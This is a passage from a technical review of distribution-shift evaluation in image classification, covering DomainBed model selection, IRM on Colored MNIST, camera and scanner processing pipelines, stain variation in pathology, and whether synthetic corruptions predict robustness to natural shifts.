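It also seems that the clients in the second test are not new. FedAvg's scores in the two conditions are identical to two decimal places at every level. Because FedAvg uses one model for everyone, this would happen if both conditions used the same clients and the second only hid their groups. A test with new clients would be harder at the higher levels. If ten clients each pick one of the 15 combinations at level 8 at random, they will use seven or eight of them on average, so an eleventh client has about a 50% chance of picking one missing from training.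 At level 1, the eleventh client's rotation would almost certainly have appeared in training.

Even so, hiding the groups reveals failures that the first test does not. Fenoglio and colleagues added random noise to the clients' summaries to protect privacy. At a strict privacy setting ($\varepsilon = 0.1$), accuracy fell only from 92.9% to 92.2% with known groups, but from 94.4% to 74.5% with inferred groups.

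### Three ways to choose settings

Every method has hyperparameters, which are settings that someone must choose before training, such as the learning rate. In ordinary machine learning, the researcher tries several values and keeps the one with the best accuracy on validation images. Under a distribution shift it is unclear where those images should come from. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that any answer involves an assumption about how the test domain relates to the training domains, so a method is incomplete until its designers specify how to choose its settings. DomainBed includes three ways:

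1. Training-domain validation sets aside 20% of each training domain, pools these images and keeps the settings with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.
2. Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains a model without one of the training domains, tests it on that domain, and repeats this for each of the others. The settings with the best average are then used to train on all the training domains. It assumes that training and test domains come from one population of domains.
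3. Oracle selection uses labelled validation images from the test domain itself. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limit it to one look at the final model for each setting and don't consider it a valid benchmark, because a real user would not have those labels.

For each method and test domain, they draw 20 random settings. They repeat the entire study three times with new settings, starting weights and splits, because a method might win only by luck in the search.

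Averaged over DomainBed's seven datasets, ERM scored 67.0% with training-domain validation, 63.8% with leave-one-domain-out and 68.9% with oracle selection. No other method beat it by more than a point under the same selection rule. The choice of rule made almost no difference to ERM on Rotated MNIST but a large difference on Colored MNIST.

### Invariant risk minimisation on Colored MNIST

In the reversed test domain of Colored MNIST, following colour scores 10% and using only shape can score up to 75%. To make a network $\Phi$ rely on features whose link to the label is stable, the practical version of IRM by Arjovsky and colleagues solves

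$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big(R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\lVert \nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\,R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big),$$

where $R^e$ is the average loss in training domain $e$ and $w$ is a number that multiplies the network's output. The second term is a penalty. It is zero if making the network slightly more or less confident would not reduce the loss in any domain.

A network that uses only colour can't eliminate the penalty in both training domains, because its ideal confidence is 80% in one and 90% in the other. If the network uses only shape, its ideal confidence is 75% in both, so the penalty disappears.

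The penalty strength, $\lambda$, determines whether colour or shape gives the lower IRM objective. The best compromise for colour is a confidence of 85%, which gives a total cross-entropy loss of 0.845 over the two domains, compared with 1.125 for shape. The penalty for that colour rule is only 0.015, so the objective is lower for colour until $\lambda$ exceeds about 19.

Tuning on validation images from the training domains favours the wrong settings. Colour predicts the label better than shape does in those images, so the search keeps settings that let the network use colour. The table gives the accuracy in the domain where the link between colour and label is reversed.

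| How the settings were chosen | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| DomainBed, training-domain validation | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| DomainBed, leave-one-domain-out | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| DomainBed, oracle selection | 30.0% | 65.2% |
| Original IRM experiment | 17.1% | 66.9% |

With oracle selection, IRM nearly matches its original result. Arjovsky and colleagues don't say in their account of the original experiment how they chose the settings, though in their other experiment they chose $\lambda$ using one of the training domains. The oracle result shows that some settings make IRM largely ignore colour, but a user without test labels can't use oracle selection to find them.

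Comparing IRM's oracle score in the table with ERM's score under training-domain validation would misleadingly give IRM a lead of 55 points. When both models are selected the same way, IRM leads by 35 points with the oracle and by 0.1 without it.

These DomainBed figures come from the July 2020 version of the paper, which compares nine methods. The conference version followed in 2021, and later results from the same test suite differ slightly. For example, ERM's average on Colored MNIST with oracle selection is 58.5% in the 2020 version, while Ramé and colleagues report 57.8%. Anyone who quotes DomainBed results should name the version as well as the selection rule.

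Leave-one-domain-out has an additional problem on Colored MNIST. When the test domain is one of the two with the normal link between colour and label, one training domain has the normal link and the other has the reversed link. A network trained on one and validated on the other will usually have learned the wrong colour rule and score 10% or 20%. An untrained network scores about 50%, so the search may select settings or early checkpoints at which the network has learned almost nothing. ERM's results fit this explanation. It scored 46.0% and 46.6% in the two normal domains with leave-one-domain-out, but 72.7% and 73.2% with training-domain validation.

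One dataset can also change the overall ranking. With oracle selection, IRM averages 69.2% over all seven datasets and ERM averages 68.9%, but without Colored MNIST, IRM's average is 1.8 points lower than ERM's.

Using only the two training domains, a researcher could discard every setting whose accuracy differs between them by more than, say, three points, and keep the most accurate of the rest. This would rule out colour, whose accuracy differs by ten points. Random guessing would pass the check but is only 50% accurate, so the researcher would select shape. This works only if a useful feature is equally accurate in every domain, which is true of Colored MNIST by design but would be false if some clients had blurrier cameras.

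For a synthetic shift with many clients, a more general approach is to tune on one kind of change and test on another. If the final test is a colour swap, the validation clients might have images with altered gamma. The researcher should settle the method and its settings before seeing any results on the swap. Revising the method after a disappointing test score uses the test shift for tuning, even if the researcher didn't run a search.

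*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) reports an improvement of 6.6% over ERM on Colored MNIST, using a small number of unlabelled images from the test domain. IRM trains without test-domain images, so the two gains are not comparable. A fair test of a method that adapts to the test domain would adapt it on one set of test-domain images, score it on another, and choose its settings without using labels from either set.

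### Averages and worst clients

With training-domain validation, ERM scores about 73% in two Colored MNIST domains and 10% in the third. The average is 52.0%, which is close to what guessing would give. Reporting the worst domain or client as well as the average makes such failures visible. It also matches IRM's stated aim of minimising the largest loss over all possible domains.

The gap between typical and worst accuracy depends on which domains the designer includes. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. When colour matched the label in 70% of the added domain's images, the baselines still did much worse in the reversed domain than elsewhere. When it matched in only 20%, so that the added domain's link was also reversed, the worst score came much closer to the others.

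The difference comes from how often colour is right across the training images. With the 70% domain added, the average is 80%, still above shape's 75%. With the 20% domain, it falls to 63%, and ordinary training has a reason to prefer shape. A benchmark can therefore test whether a method resists a misleading cue only if that cue is the better predictor in training.

When there are many clients, the worst client's accuracy can be low by chance. Suppose 100 clients all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the researcher tests each on 100 images. Chance alone will put the lowest score near 70%, and more clients or fewer images would lower it further. The tenth percentile is more stable, and retesting a weak client on fresh images would show whether its low score was due to chance. Yuan and colleagues recommend reporting the spread across clients separately for participating and new clients, because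 new clients more often have very low accuracy.

### Variation between runs

Three repetitions are enough to reveal an unstable method but not to measure small differences. DomainBed reports ERM's accuracy on PACS as 85.7% with a standard error of 0.5 points. With three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors, or about 2.2 points, on each side of the mean, so a one-point lead on that dataset could easily be due to chance.

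The scores of some methods vary far more. DANN, which trains a network to hide the domain of each image, scored 98.9% at 15° on Rotated MNIST with training-domain validation. With leave-one-domain-out validation it scored 78.1%, with a standard error of 16.5 points, which suggests that at least one of the three runs failed badly. In Fenoglio and colleagues' tests, IFCA averaged 86.1% at level 5 with known groups, with a standard deviation of 18.9 points.

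In a test with random maps, part of the variation comes from the maps and part from training. Suppose a researcher trains $R$ times and tests each model on $K$ newly drawn clients. If accuracy has a standard deviation of $\sigma_c$ between clients and $\sigma_r$ between training runs, the standard error of the overall average is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_c^2}{RK} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{R}}.$$

With $\sigma_c = 10$ points and $\sigma_r = 2$ points, the standard error is 1.7 points for three runs with 20 test clients per run. Testing on 200 clients per run reduces it to 1.2 points, and doing ten runs with 20 clients per run reduces it to 0.9 points. Extra test clients take little computation, so it makes sense to add them first, but beyond a few hundred per run, only more training runs will make the average noticeably more precise.

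## Checking the shift against real cameras and scanners

Real cameras apply affine changes in only some of their processing steps, and those changes often differ from one picture to the next. The usual justification for an affine test, however, is the assumption by Reisizadeh and colleagues that each device distorts all its pictures with the same affine map.

### From the sensor to the file

A camera sensor records a single colour at each pixel. A chip then turns these raw values into a picture in several steps, as Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues describe in *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021). *A Reference-Free Framework for Evaluating Single-Frame ISP Pipelines* (2026) uses a similar sequence. The order of the steps varies somewhat between cameras.

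| Step | What it does | Affine in the pixel values? |
|---|---|---|
| Black level | Subtracts the small value that the sensor reports in darkness | Yes, an offset |
| Lens shading | Brightens the edges of the frame, where less light arrives | Yes, a gain per pixel |
| Demosaicing | Fills in the two missing colours at each pixel | No, because the weights depend on nearby edges |
| White balance | Removes the tint of the light | Yes, a gain per channel |
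| Colour conversion | Translates the sensor's colours into standard ones | Yes, a 3 × 3 matrix |
| Denoising and sharpening | Smooths noise and strengthens edges | Only with simple fixed filters |
| Gamma and tone adjustment | Brightens dark areas and compresses bright ones | No |
| JPEG compression | Rounds away fine detail | No |

No step resembles a dense random $\Lambda$, which mixes each pixel with others all over the frame. The recipe by Farnia and colleagues, which gives each pixel its own gain and offset, is a little closer because lens shading also scales each pixel by its own gain. But shading changes smoothly from the centre to the edges, whereas their gains are independent across pixels.

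A gain on the raw values can still be a gain after some of the later steps. If the tone adjustment is a pure power law, then $(gu)^{1/\gamma} = g^{1/\gamma}u^{1/\gamma}$, so a gain of 1.25 on the raw red values becomes a gain of 1.11 in the finished file when $\gamma = 2.2$. But in a real camera, the colour conversion mixes the channels first, and the tone curve is rarely a pure power law.

Measurements confirm that the last processing steps make a camera's response to light nonlinear. In *Standardized spectral and radiometric calibration of consumer cameras* (2019), the correlation between light and raw pixel value was 0.999 for a pixel of an iPhone SE and 0.998 for one of a Galaxy S8. In the JPEG files, it fell to 0.956 and 0.918. The standard gamma curve with an exponent of 2.2 didn't fit well either, as nearly every pixel deviated from it by more than 7% on the iPhone and 13% on the Galaxy.

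The assumption of one fixed map per device has more serious problems. White balance follows the light in the scene, the black level often depends on the camera settings, and the chip adjusts the shading correction slightly for each frame. A phone may also contain several cameras, and *Beyond Calibration* (2025) shows a large colour difference between the telephoto and main cameras of one iPhone. A client that stores a user's photographs may therefore hold images with many different distortions.

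A fixed map works better for raw values under known light. *Improved Mapping Between Illuminations and Sensors for RAW Images* (2025) translates colours between cameras with a small neural network. The remaining error, measured as an angle between colours, was about 0.4° between two similar Samsung phones and 1.1° to 1.3° between either phone and a Canon camera. But when the light changed, scaling each colour channel separately left much larger errors on coloured surfaces than more flexible corrections did.

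### Changing the processing instead of the picture

If raw files are available, a researcher can change one processing step and run the rest of the pipeline as usual. Afifi and Brown (2019), in *What Else Can Fool Deep Learning?*, used images rendered this way to imitate a camera that misjudges the colour of the light. They started with 1,797 correctly balanced photographs, each with ten versions rendered in other settings. For each pair of correct and altered versions, they fitted a 3 × 9 matrix that maps the original red, green and blue values, their squares and their products to the new colours. To alter a new photograph, they blended the matrices of the 25 photographs with the most similar colours, so the change depends on the picture as well as the camera setting.

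They then tested classifiers on real raw photographs rendered with different white balance settings. AlexNet, a standard network, scored 79.2% with automatic white balance and 73.4% with the other settings. Training with the realistic colour changes raised the score on those other settings to 78.8%, and training with a random offset per channel, a simple affine change, raised it to 77.9%. For a smaller network, the gains were 9.2 and 7.1 points respectively. In these tests, affine augmentation gave most of the benefit of the realistic changes, even though an affine map can describe a camera error poorly.

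A synthetic shift that describes real camera differences poorly is a bigger problem when it is used as a test. In *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images*, Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022) collected raw microscope images of blood cells and processed them in twelve ways, using every combination of three demosaicing, two sharpening and two denoising methods. When the processing differed between training and testing, average accuracy fell only from 82% to 80%. Applying standard corruptions to the finished images lowered it to 55%.

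That contrast overstates the difference between real and synthetic shifts. The twelve pipelines used the same white balance and gamma settings, and the severity of the corruptions was not matched to any camera. Oala and colleagues also report that none of the three best training pipelines under changed processing were among the three best under corruptions. With twelve pipelines, two unrelated rankings would have no overlap in their top three 38% of the time, so this is weak evidence that testing with corruptions leads to choosing the wrong training pipeline.

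A synthetic shift that changes pixel values as much as a real shift may not have the same effect on a classifier. In a search for harmful processing settings, changes to the blur setting altered the images almost twice as much as changes to the black level, but reduced accuracy by about a third less.

### Nine phones in a dark room

Kim, Ghasemi and colleagues (2024), in *HeteroSwitch*, isolated the effect of the device by photographing the same pictures with nine phones: an expensive, a mid-range and a cheap model from each of Samsung, LG and Google. Each phone stood on a tripod in a dark room and photographed a monitor showing ImageNet pictures from 12 classes. The researchers kept both the raw data and the files produced by each phone's camera app.

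Kim and colleagues trained a model on one phone's photographs and tested it on another's, for every pair of phones. Accuracy fell by 19.4% on average. They express their other results as relative changes, so this probably means a loss of about a fifth of the original accuracy, not 19.4 percentage points. The losses ranged from 1.0%, for a model trained on the Pixel 2 and tested on the Pixel 5, to 50.7%, for one trained on the Galaxy S9 and tested on the Galaxy S22.

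Brand is a poor guide to which phones are alike. In the published results, the average loss is 20.1% between phones of the same make and 19.2% between phones of different makes. The same-make average is high mainly because of the three Samsung phones, which have an average loss of 31% among themselves, compared with about 15% within each of the other two brands. The loss also depends on which phone is used for training, so a single distance between two devices can't predict it in both directions. Training on the S22 and testing on the S9 gave a loss of 21.9%, less than half the loss in the opposite direction.

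The losses were larger with raw data. They averaged 31.7% to 56.4% depending on the test phone, compared with 13.3% to 33.6% for finished photographs. The phones' processing therefore seems to remove more of the difference between sensors than it adds.

Kim and colleagues also processed raw data themselves, changing one step at a time. Leaving out white balance reduced accuracy by 56.0%, and leaving out the tone step reduced it by 49.2%. So a classifier depends on both steps, but these figures don't measure how much phones differ, because no ordinary camera app leaves either step out. Without gamma, for example, a pixel that receives 20% of the maximum light gets a value of 51 instead of about 124.

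The proposed remedy, HeteroSwitch, applies random white balance gains and random gamma to a client's training images when the shared model's loss on that client's images is below a running average of past losses. A loss this low suggests that the model already fits that kind of device well. If the loss stays low, HeteroSwitch also averages the model weights over that client's training steps.

In a simulated federation with phones in proportion to their market share, HeteroSwitch raised average accuracy from 64.01% to 67.38% and accuracy on the worst unseen phone from 61.17% to 64.71%. Applying the random changes alone to all clients raised average accuracy to 66.81%, which is 83% of the full gain.

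Nearly all of that benefit must have come from gamma, because the white balance change was too small to matter. The search included white balance gains from 0.1 to 1.9, but the appendix gives the chosen range as 0.999 to 1.001, which changes a pixel by at most a quarter of a brightness level. Gamma varied from 0.1 to 1.9, enough to turn a mid-grey of 128 into anything from 238 to 69. One possible reason for the narrow white balance range is that every photograph shows the same monitor, so the phones' estimates of the colour of the light differed little. Photographs taken in sunlight, shade and lamplight would test white balance better.

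### One method on three kinds of data

Kim and colleagues also tested HeteroSwitch on a synthetic shift and on users' own photographs. For the synthetic shift, they applied ten random combinations of contrast, brightness, saturation and hue to CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The users' photographs come from *FLAIR* (Song, Granqvist and Talwar, 2022), a dataset of 429,078 pictures by 51,414 Flickr users. The table also includes FedProx, which discourages clients from moving far from the shared model, and q-FedAvg, which gives more weight to clients with high losses.

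| | Recoloured CIFAR-100 | Phone photographs | FLAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Accuracy | Accuracy | Average precision |
| FedAvg | 38.34% | 64.01% | 47.72% |
| FedProx | not reported | 65.16% | 47.07% |
| q-FedAvg | not reported | 64.95% | 47.25% |
| HeteroSwitch | about 47.7% | 67.38% | 47.80% |
| Relative gain over FedAvg | 24.4% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Variance between devices, FedAvg | 212.97 | 8.63 | 265.79 |
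| Change in variance with HeteroSwitch | −43.9% | −79.5% | −6.3% |

The gain shrank from 24.4% on the synthetic shift to almost nothing on FLAIR. FedProx and q-FedAvg beat FedAvg on the phone photographs but scored below it on FLAIR. FedProx lowered precision on FLAIR and raised the variance by 18%, although someone relying on the phone test alone would have expected it to help.

The whole decline can't be attributed to realism, because the labels, metric and network also change between the columns. CIFAR-100 and the phone photographs have one label per picture, but a FLAIR picture can have several. Average precision measures how well a model ranks pictures for each label, so a point of it isn't comparable with a point of accuracy. The network matters too, and Kim and colleagues used a simple network on CIFAR-100 but MobileNetV3 on the phone photographs. When they replaced MobileNetV3 with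 ShuffleNet on the same photographs, HeteroSwitch lowered average accuracy from 67.09% to 64.76%.

The synthetic shift was also much stronger than the one between phones. Taking the square root of the variance gives a standard deviation of 14.6 points between the ten artificial devices and 2.9 between the phones. The gain on CIFAR-100 may be larger partly because the method had more lost performance to recover. Random gamma also closely resembles the brightness and contrast changes in the CIFAR-100 test.

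In FLAIR, differences between devices are hard to separate from differences between their users. Users photograph different subjects in different places, and the most active 2.3% of users took as many pictures as all the others combined. If owners of one camera mostly photograph birds and owners of another mostly photograph food, precision will vary between devices even if the cameras are identical.

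Song and colleagues tested how distinctive each user's pixel values are, using pictures from the most common class, "structure". They measured how far each user's average histogram of pixel values lay from the overall average, then repeated the measurement after dividing the pictures at random among simulated users, with the same number of pictures per user. The real users differed only slightly more than the simulated ones. If every user's camera had a strong fixed distortion of brightness or colour, the difference should have been clear. However, these histograms don't measure sharpness, and any pattern would be harder to see if users own several cameras or edit their pictures.

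A cleaner comparison would keep the 12 classes, MobileNetV3 and accuracy as the measure, and change only the source of the shift. One version would use the nine phones' photographs of the ImageNet pictures. The other would apply artificial colour changes to the original pictures, with their strength set so that FedAvg's accuracy varies as much as it does across the phones.

### Stained tissue from different hospitals

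The natural colour shift in tissue slides is easier to describe because it comes largely from two dyes, blue-purple haematoxylin and pink eosin. In Camelyon, a collection of lymph node slides, images from one Dutch hospital are markedly more purple than those from another, as *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates.

An affine map is not the natural description of this shift. Light fades exponentially as it passes through dye, so the amount of dye is proportional to the optical density, $-\ln(I/255)$, where $I$ is the pixel value. If a laboratory's staining is $\alpha$ times as strong for both dyes, the pixel becomes

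$$I' = 255\,(I/255)^{\alpha}.$$

Multiplying the optical density by $\alpha$ is a gamma adjustment of the pixel values. With $\alpha = 1.4$, a pink of (230, 150, 190) becomes (221, 121, 169), while the white glass around the tissue stays white. Adding a constant to the optical density instead multiplies the pixel values by a constant factor.

Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, applied this knowledge to Camelyon17, where a classifier must detect tumours in slides from hospitals absent from training. They randomly varied how strongly each of the two dyes coloured the training images. Accuracy rose to 90.5%, compared with 75.3% for the best alternative.

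Gao and colleagues call such an augmentation "targeted" because it varies features irrelevant to the label and preserves useful ones, even if the useful ones also differ between hospitals. In Camelyon17, one training hospital has more patients with advanced cancer, so signs of disease stage vary by hospital but still help identify tumours.

Their theory explains why ordinary training may not learn to ignore stain colour. Suppose hospitals can differ in $p$ independent ways and training includes only $D < p$ of them. In a linear model with unlimited images per hospital, the expected error above the best achievable is at least

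$$C\left(1 - \frac{D}{p}\right),$$

where $C$ is the excess error of a model that ignores every feature that varies between hospitals, useful or not. With three hospitals and 100 ways of differing, the bound is 97% of $C$, however many slides each hospital supplies. Targeted augmentation removes the irrelevant ways of differing, so fewer hospitals are enough.

The benefit was much smaller with a strong pretrained network. When Gao and colleagues started from CLIP, the colour changes raised accuracy in the unseen hospital from 96.0% to 97.1%. A large gain for a network trained from scratch is therefore weak evidence of a similar gain for current models.

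However, pretraining has not removed the shift. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten large models pretrained on tissue images and found that most grouped images more clearly by hospital than by biological class. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) found that the output for the same tissue can change with the scanner.

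*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) trains seven such models to give matching features to the same tissue under different stains and scanners. The training pairs come from PLISM, a dataset introduced in *Registered multi-device/staining histology image dataset for domain-agnostic machine learning models*. The dataset contains aligned images of 46 types of human tissue, prepared with 13 staining procedures and captured on 13 devices, including smartphones. Robustness is measured by an index that takes an image's neighbours that match it in either class or hospital, but not both, and gives the fraction that match in class. Across the seven models, the index rose from 0.47–0.86 before fine-tuning to 0.84–0.91 after it.

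The researchers used that index to decide when to stop training, so it isn't an independent test. Average performance also improved for all seven models on 38 other classification tasks, which weren't used in that decision. The researchers note that colour adjustments don't address scanner differences in optics, resolution or compression.

A simulation can use measured stains instead of invented ones. In *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology*, Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) measured the colour and strength of both dyes for 11 stainings and seven scanners in PLISM. They then altered slides from 738 patients with bowel cancer to match the measured extremes, and ran 306 models that predict a genetic feature of the tumour. Across conditions, AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative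 one) varied by 0.007 for the steadiest model and 0.079 for the least steady. Models with a higher AUC on the original slides were only slightly steadier (correlation −0.28), so that AUC is a poor substitute for testing models on altered slides.

In their measurements, the colour contrast between the dyes varied more across staining procedures than across scanners, but the measured strength of the dyes varied slightly more across scanners. A test that changes staining strength therefore also imitates part of the difference between scanners.

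### Fitting the proposed map to real images

Before attributing a synthetic shift to cameras or scanners, a researcher should fit the proposed map to real images and report how much of the difference it explains. Let $x_i^A$ and $x_i^B$ be aligned images of the same scene from devices A and B, and let $T$ be the fitted map. The explained share is

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert x_i^B - T(x_i^A)\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert x_i^B - x_i^A\rVert^2}.$$

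A perfect map gives 1, and a map no better than leaving A's images alone gives 0.

If B differs from A only by a gamma of 1.4 and pixel values are spread evenly over the range, the images differ by about 23 brightness levels (root mean square). The best gain and offset reduce this to 9 levels, so $E$ is 85%. The pixel values of the two images have a correlation above 0.99 even before the correction, so almost any map would look good if judged by correlation alone.

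The procedure has six steps:

1. Collect pairs. PLISM supplies them for tissue, as does *SCORPION* (2025), which has 480 regions from 48 slides, each scanned on five machines. For phones, the set-up of Kim and colleagues works with any pictures on a monitor, but real scenes under several kinds of light are better.
2. Align the images. *SCORPION* matches visible landmarks and then applies a geometric affine map. Any remaining misalignment looks like a difference in pixel values, so it helps to compare slightly blurred copies as well.
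3. Fit maps of increasing flexibility on some of the scenes and calculate $E$ on the rest. *Semi-Supervised Raw-to-Raw Mapping* (2021) describes the basic fit, a matrix applied to the colour values with or without polynomial terms. A sensible order is a gain and offset per channel, then a full 3 × 3 matrix with an offset, then the 3 × 9 polynomial.
4. Fit one map per device, then a separate map for each image. For the separate maps, use half the pixels to fit and the other half to calculate $E$. If $E$ is 40% with one map per device and 90% with one per image, the form of the map is reasonable but the device has no fixed distortion.
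5. Take two pictures of the same scene with the same device. Their difference is noise that no map can explain.
6. Test a classifier on A's images, on B's images, and on A's images after applying $T$. If it scores 80%, 60% and 75%, the map reproduces only 5 of the 20 lost points, whatever the value of $E$.

In *One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models*, Hou and Huang (2026) report a similar result for features instead of pixels. They used pairs from *SCORPION* to learn a map between scanners, which reduced the average distance between features by 16.3% to 38.5%, but most of the distance remained. A 38.5% fall in distance corresponds to a fall of about 62% in squared distance, so a paper should state which one it uses.

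Without paired images, a researcher can match images by class and setting and compare the means and covariances of their colours before and after the map. This comparison gives weaker evidence, because differences in subject can look like differences between cameras, but it may be the only option for photographs such as those in FLAIR.

Researchers can also use the fitted maps to set the severity of the synthetic test. With maps from nine phones, they can draw simulated clients' gains and gammas from the fitted range and mark that range on the accuracy curve. Results outside this range may still be useful as a stress test, but they don't show how a classifier would perform on another phone.

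## Whether success on synthetic shifts predicts success on natural ones

Classifiers that are more accurate on unshifted images usually do better on shifted ones too, whether the shift is synthetic or comes from a natural change such as a new camera. Scores on a synthetic test and a natural one can therefore rise together across a set of models even if no model has extra robustness. A researcher has to control for accuracy on unshifted images to find out whether one kind of robustness predicts the other.

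### Effective and relative robustness

Let $\mathrm{acc}_1$ be a model's accuracy on the standard test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ its accuracy on the shifted one. Taori and colleagues define the effective robustness of a model $f$ as

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

where $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. To estimate $\beta$, they plot 78 models trained without any robustness method and fit a straight line. Both axes use log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%.

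In their example, one model falls from 80% to 75% and another from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted images, but it loses 14 points while the first loses only 5. The example gives no baseline, but if the shift lowered an ordinary model's log-odds by 0.5, that model would fall from 80% to 70.8%, or from 90% to 84.5%. The first model's effective robustness would then be +4.2 points and the second's −8.5.

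Relative robustness measures what a robustness method does to one particular model. If $f'$ is the model $f$ after the method has been applied, then

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

A useful method needs both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness. A method that turned the second model into the first would raise effective robustness by 12.7 points, but its relative robustness would be −1 point because accuracy on the shifted images would drop from 76% to 75%.

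Effective robustness alone is easy to inflate. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) points out that mixing a model's answers with random guesses raises the model above the baseline. If a ten-class model scores 90% on the original test set and 84.5% on the shifted one, exactly on the baseline above, replacing half its answers with random guesses lowers those scores to 50.0% and 47.3%. The baseline for a model with 50% original accuracy is 37.8% on the shifted set, so the altered model has an effective robustness of +9.5 points and a relative robustness of −37.3 points.

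### What 204 ImageNet models showed in 2020

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. Their main natural test was ImageNetV2, a new test set whose makers repeated ImageNet's original collection process. Among the models with a robustness method or extra training data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with average accuracy on corrupted images and −0.05 with accuracy under adversarial attack. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes, both correlations were slightly negative. On two collections of single video frames, the correlation with accuracy on corrupted images was higher, at 0.61 and 0.52.

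The low figures for ImageNetV2 are partly due to a lack of variation. Nearly all the models had an effective robustness between −1.4 and +2.1 points there, so there was little for a synthetic test to predict, and sampling error in a test set of 10,000 images makes such small differences hard to measure. Lack of variation can't be the whole explanation, though, because effective robustness reached 29.1 points on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, toys, sculptures and other renditions, and the correlation with corruptions was still only 0.35. That correlation rose to 0.76 when the comparison covered only robustness methods other than adversarial training.

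An average over many corruptions can also hide useful ones. The table gives correlations for the same models' effective robustness on single operations. "Saved" means the images came from the public benchmark's JPEG files, and "in memory" means the researchers' own code generated them without that compression.

| Operation | ImageNetV2, saved | ImageNetV2, in memory | ObjectNet, saved | Worst of nearby video frames, saved |
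|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| Saturation | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Contrast | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.28 | −0.61 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.71 |

Brightness and saturation, which resemble the pixel-value and colour maps in federated tests, predict ImageNetV2 best. But both figures fall by about 0.2 when the corrupted images are not first saved as JPEGs, so part of the link may come from compression or details of the code. Noise is almost unrelated to ImageNetV2 but has the strongest relation in the table to video, where the score depends on the worst frame among near-identical neighbours. Adversarially trained models probably explain much of the video column. They are unusually consistent from frame to frame, and Taori and colleagues found that they do worse than usual on contrast.

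Even the stronger correlations don't mean that training on an operation will improve robustness to natural shifts. A ResNet-50 with standard training scored 76.1% on ImageNet and had an effective robustness of −0.36 points on ImageNetV2. Versions trained on altered brightness, saturation and contrast had about the same effective robustness (−0.28, −0.27 and −0.42 respectively), and their ImageNet accuracy was 0.9 to 4.1 points lower. The version trained on altered saturation lost only 1% in accuracy when saturation changed, compared with 12% for the baseline, but its loss on video was 18%, close to the baseline's 19%.

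Ignoring standard accuracy can make the correlation between synthetic and natural robustness look much stronger. *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reported correlations near 0.95 between robustness on video and accuracy under changes of brightness, hue and saturation. Taori and colleagues controlled for standard accuracy, used more carefully checked videos, and found correlations between 0.1 and 0.5.

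### Synthetic augmentation that did help

Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion and called their results a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks. They introduced ImageNet-R, which has 30,000 images in 200 classes, and DeepAugment, which distorts training images by passing them through an image-processing network with randomly scrambled weights and signals.

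An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of the renditions in ImageNet-R. Training with DeepAugment and AugMix together reduced this to 53.2%, but the error on ordinary photographs of the same classes stayed at about 8%, so better accuracy on ordinary photographs can't explain the gain. Taori and colleagues tested the same model and reached the same conclusion, measuring an effective robustness of 10.2 points on ImageNet-R. They also found that DeepAugment gave no effective robustness on ImageNetV2 or ObjectNet.

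Hendrycks and colleagues also collected 1,000 photographs that were blurry when taken. Every type of method that helped on synthetic corruptions (larger models, self-attention, augmentation and pretraining) helped on these too. On two other natural shifts the benefit disappeared:

- For shop fronts from Google StreetView, a ResNet-50 had an error of 27.2% on pictures from the newer camera system used in training and 28.6% on pictures from an older one. With AugMix the figures were 26.6% and 28.0%, so the gap stayed at 1.4 points. On pictures from France the error was 56.7% without AugMix and 55.4% with it.
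- For clothing photographs, average precision fell from 77.6% to 55.1% when the size, viewpoint, zoom or visibility of the clothes changed. AugMix raised the second figure by 2.2 points, but it raised the first by 2.8.

The StreetView result is the only one here that isolates a change of camera. It provides little evidence about which methods would help with a severe camera shift, because this one lowered performance by only 1.4 points.

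One explanation for these results is that augmentation helps when it alters the same features as the natural shift. DeepAugment and AugMix disturb textures and fine detail, and paintings and blurry photographs differ from sharp photographs in those respects. French shop fronts differ from American ones in their architecture, which these methods don't imitate. If so, robustness to synthetic shifts transfers to some natural shifts but not others, which is consistent with Hendrycks and colleagues finding no method that helped in every test.

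### Synthetic snow and real snow

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* finds that they mostly are. The researchers tested models that label every pixel of a street scene, all trained on Cityscapes, a set of photographs taken in ordinary weather. They compared the models' performance on 15 synthetic corruptions at medium severity with their performance on ACDC, a set of real street scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. The score is the mean intersection over union, which is the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes.

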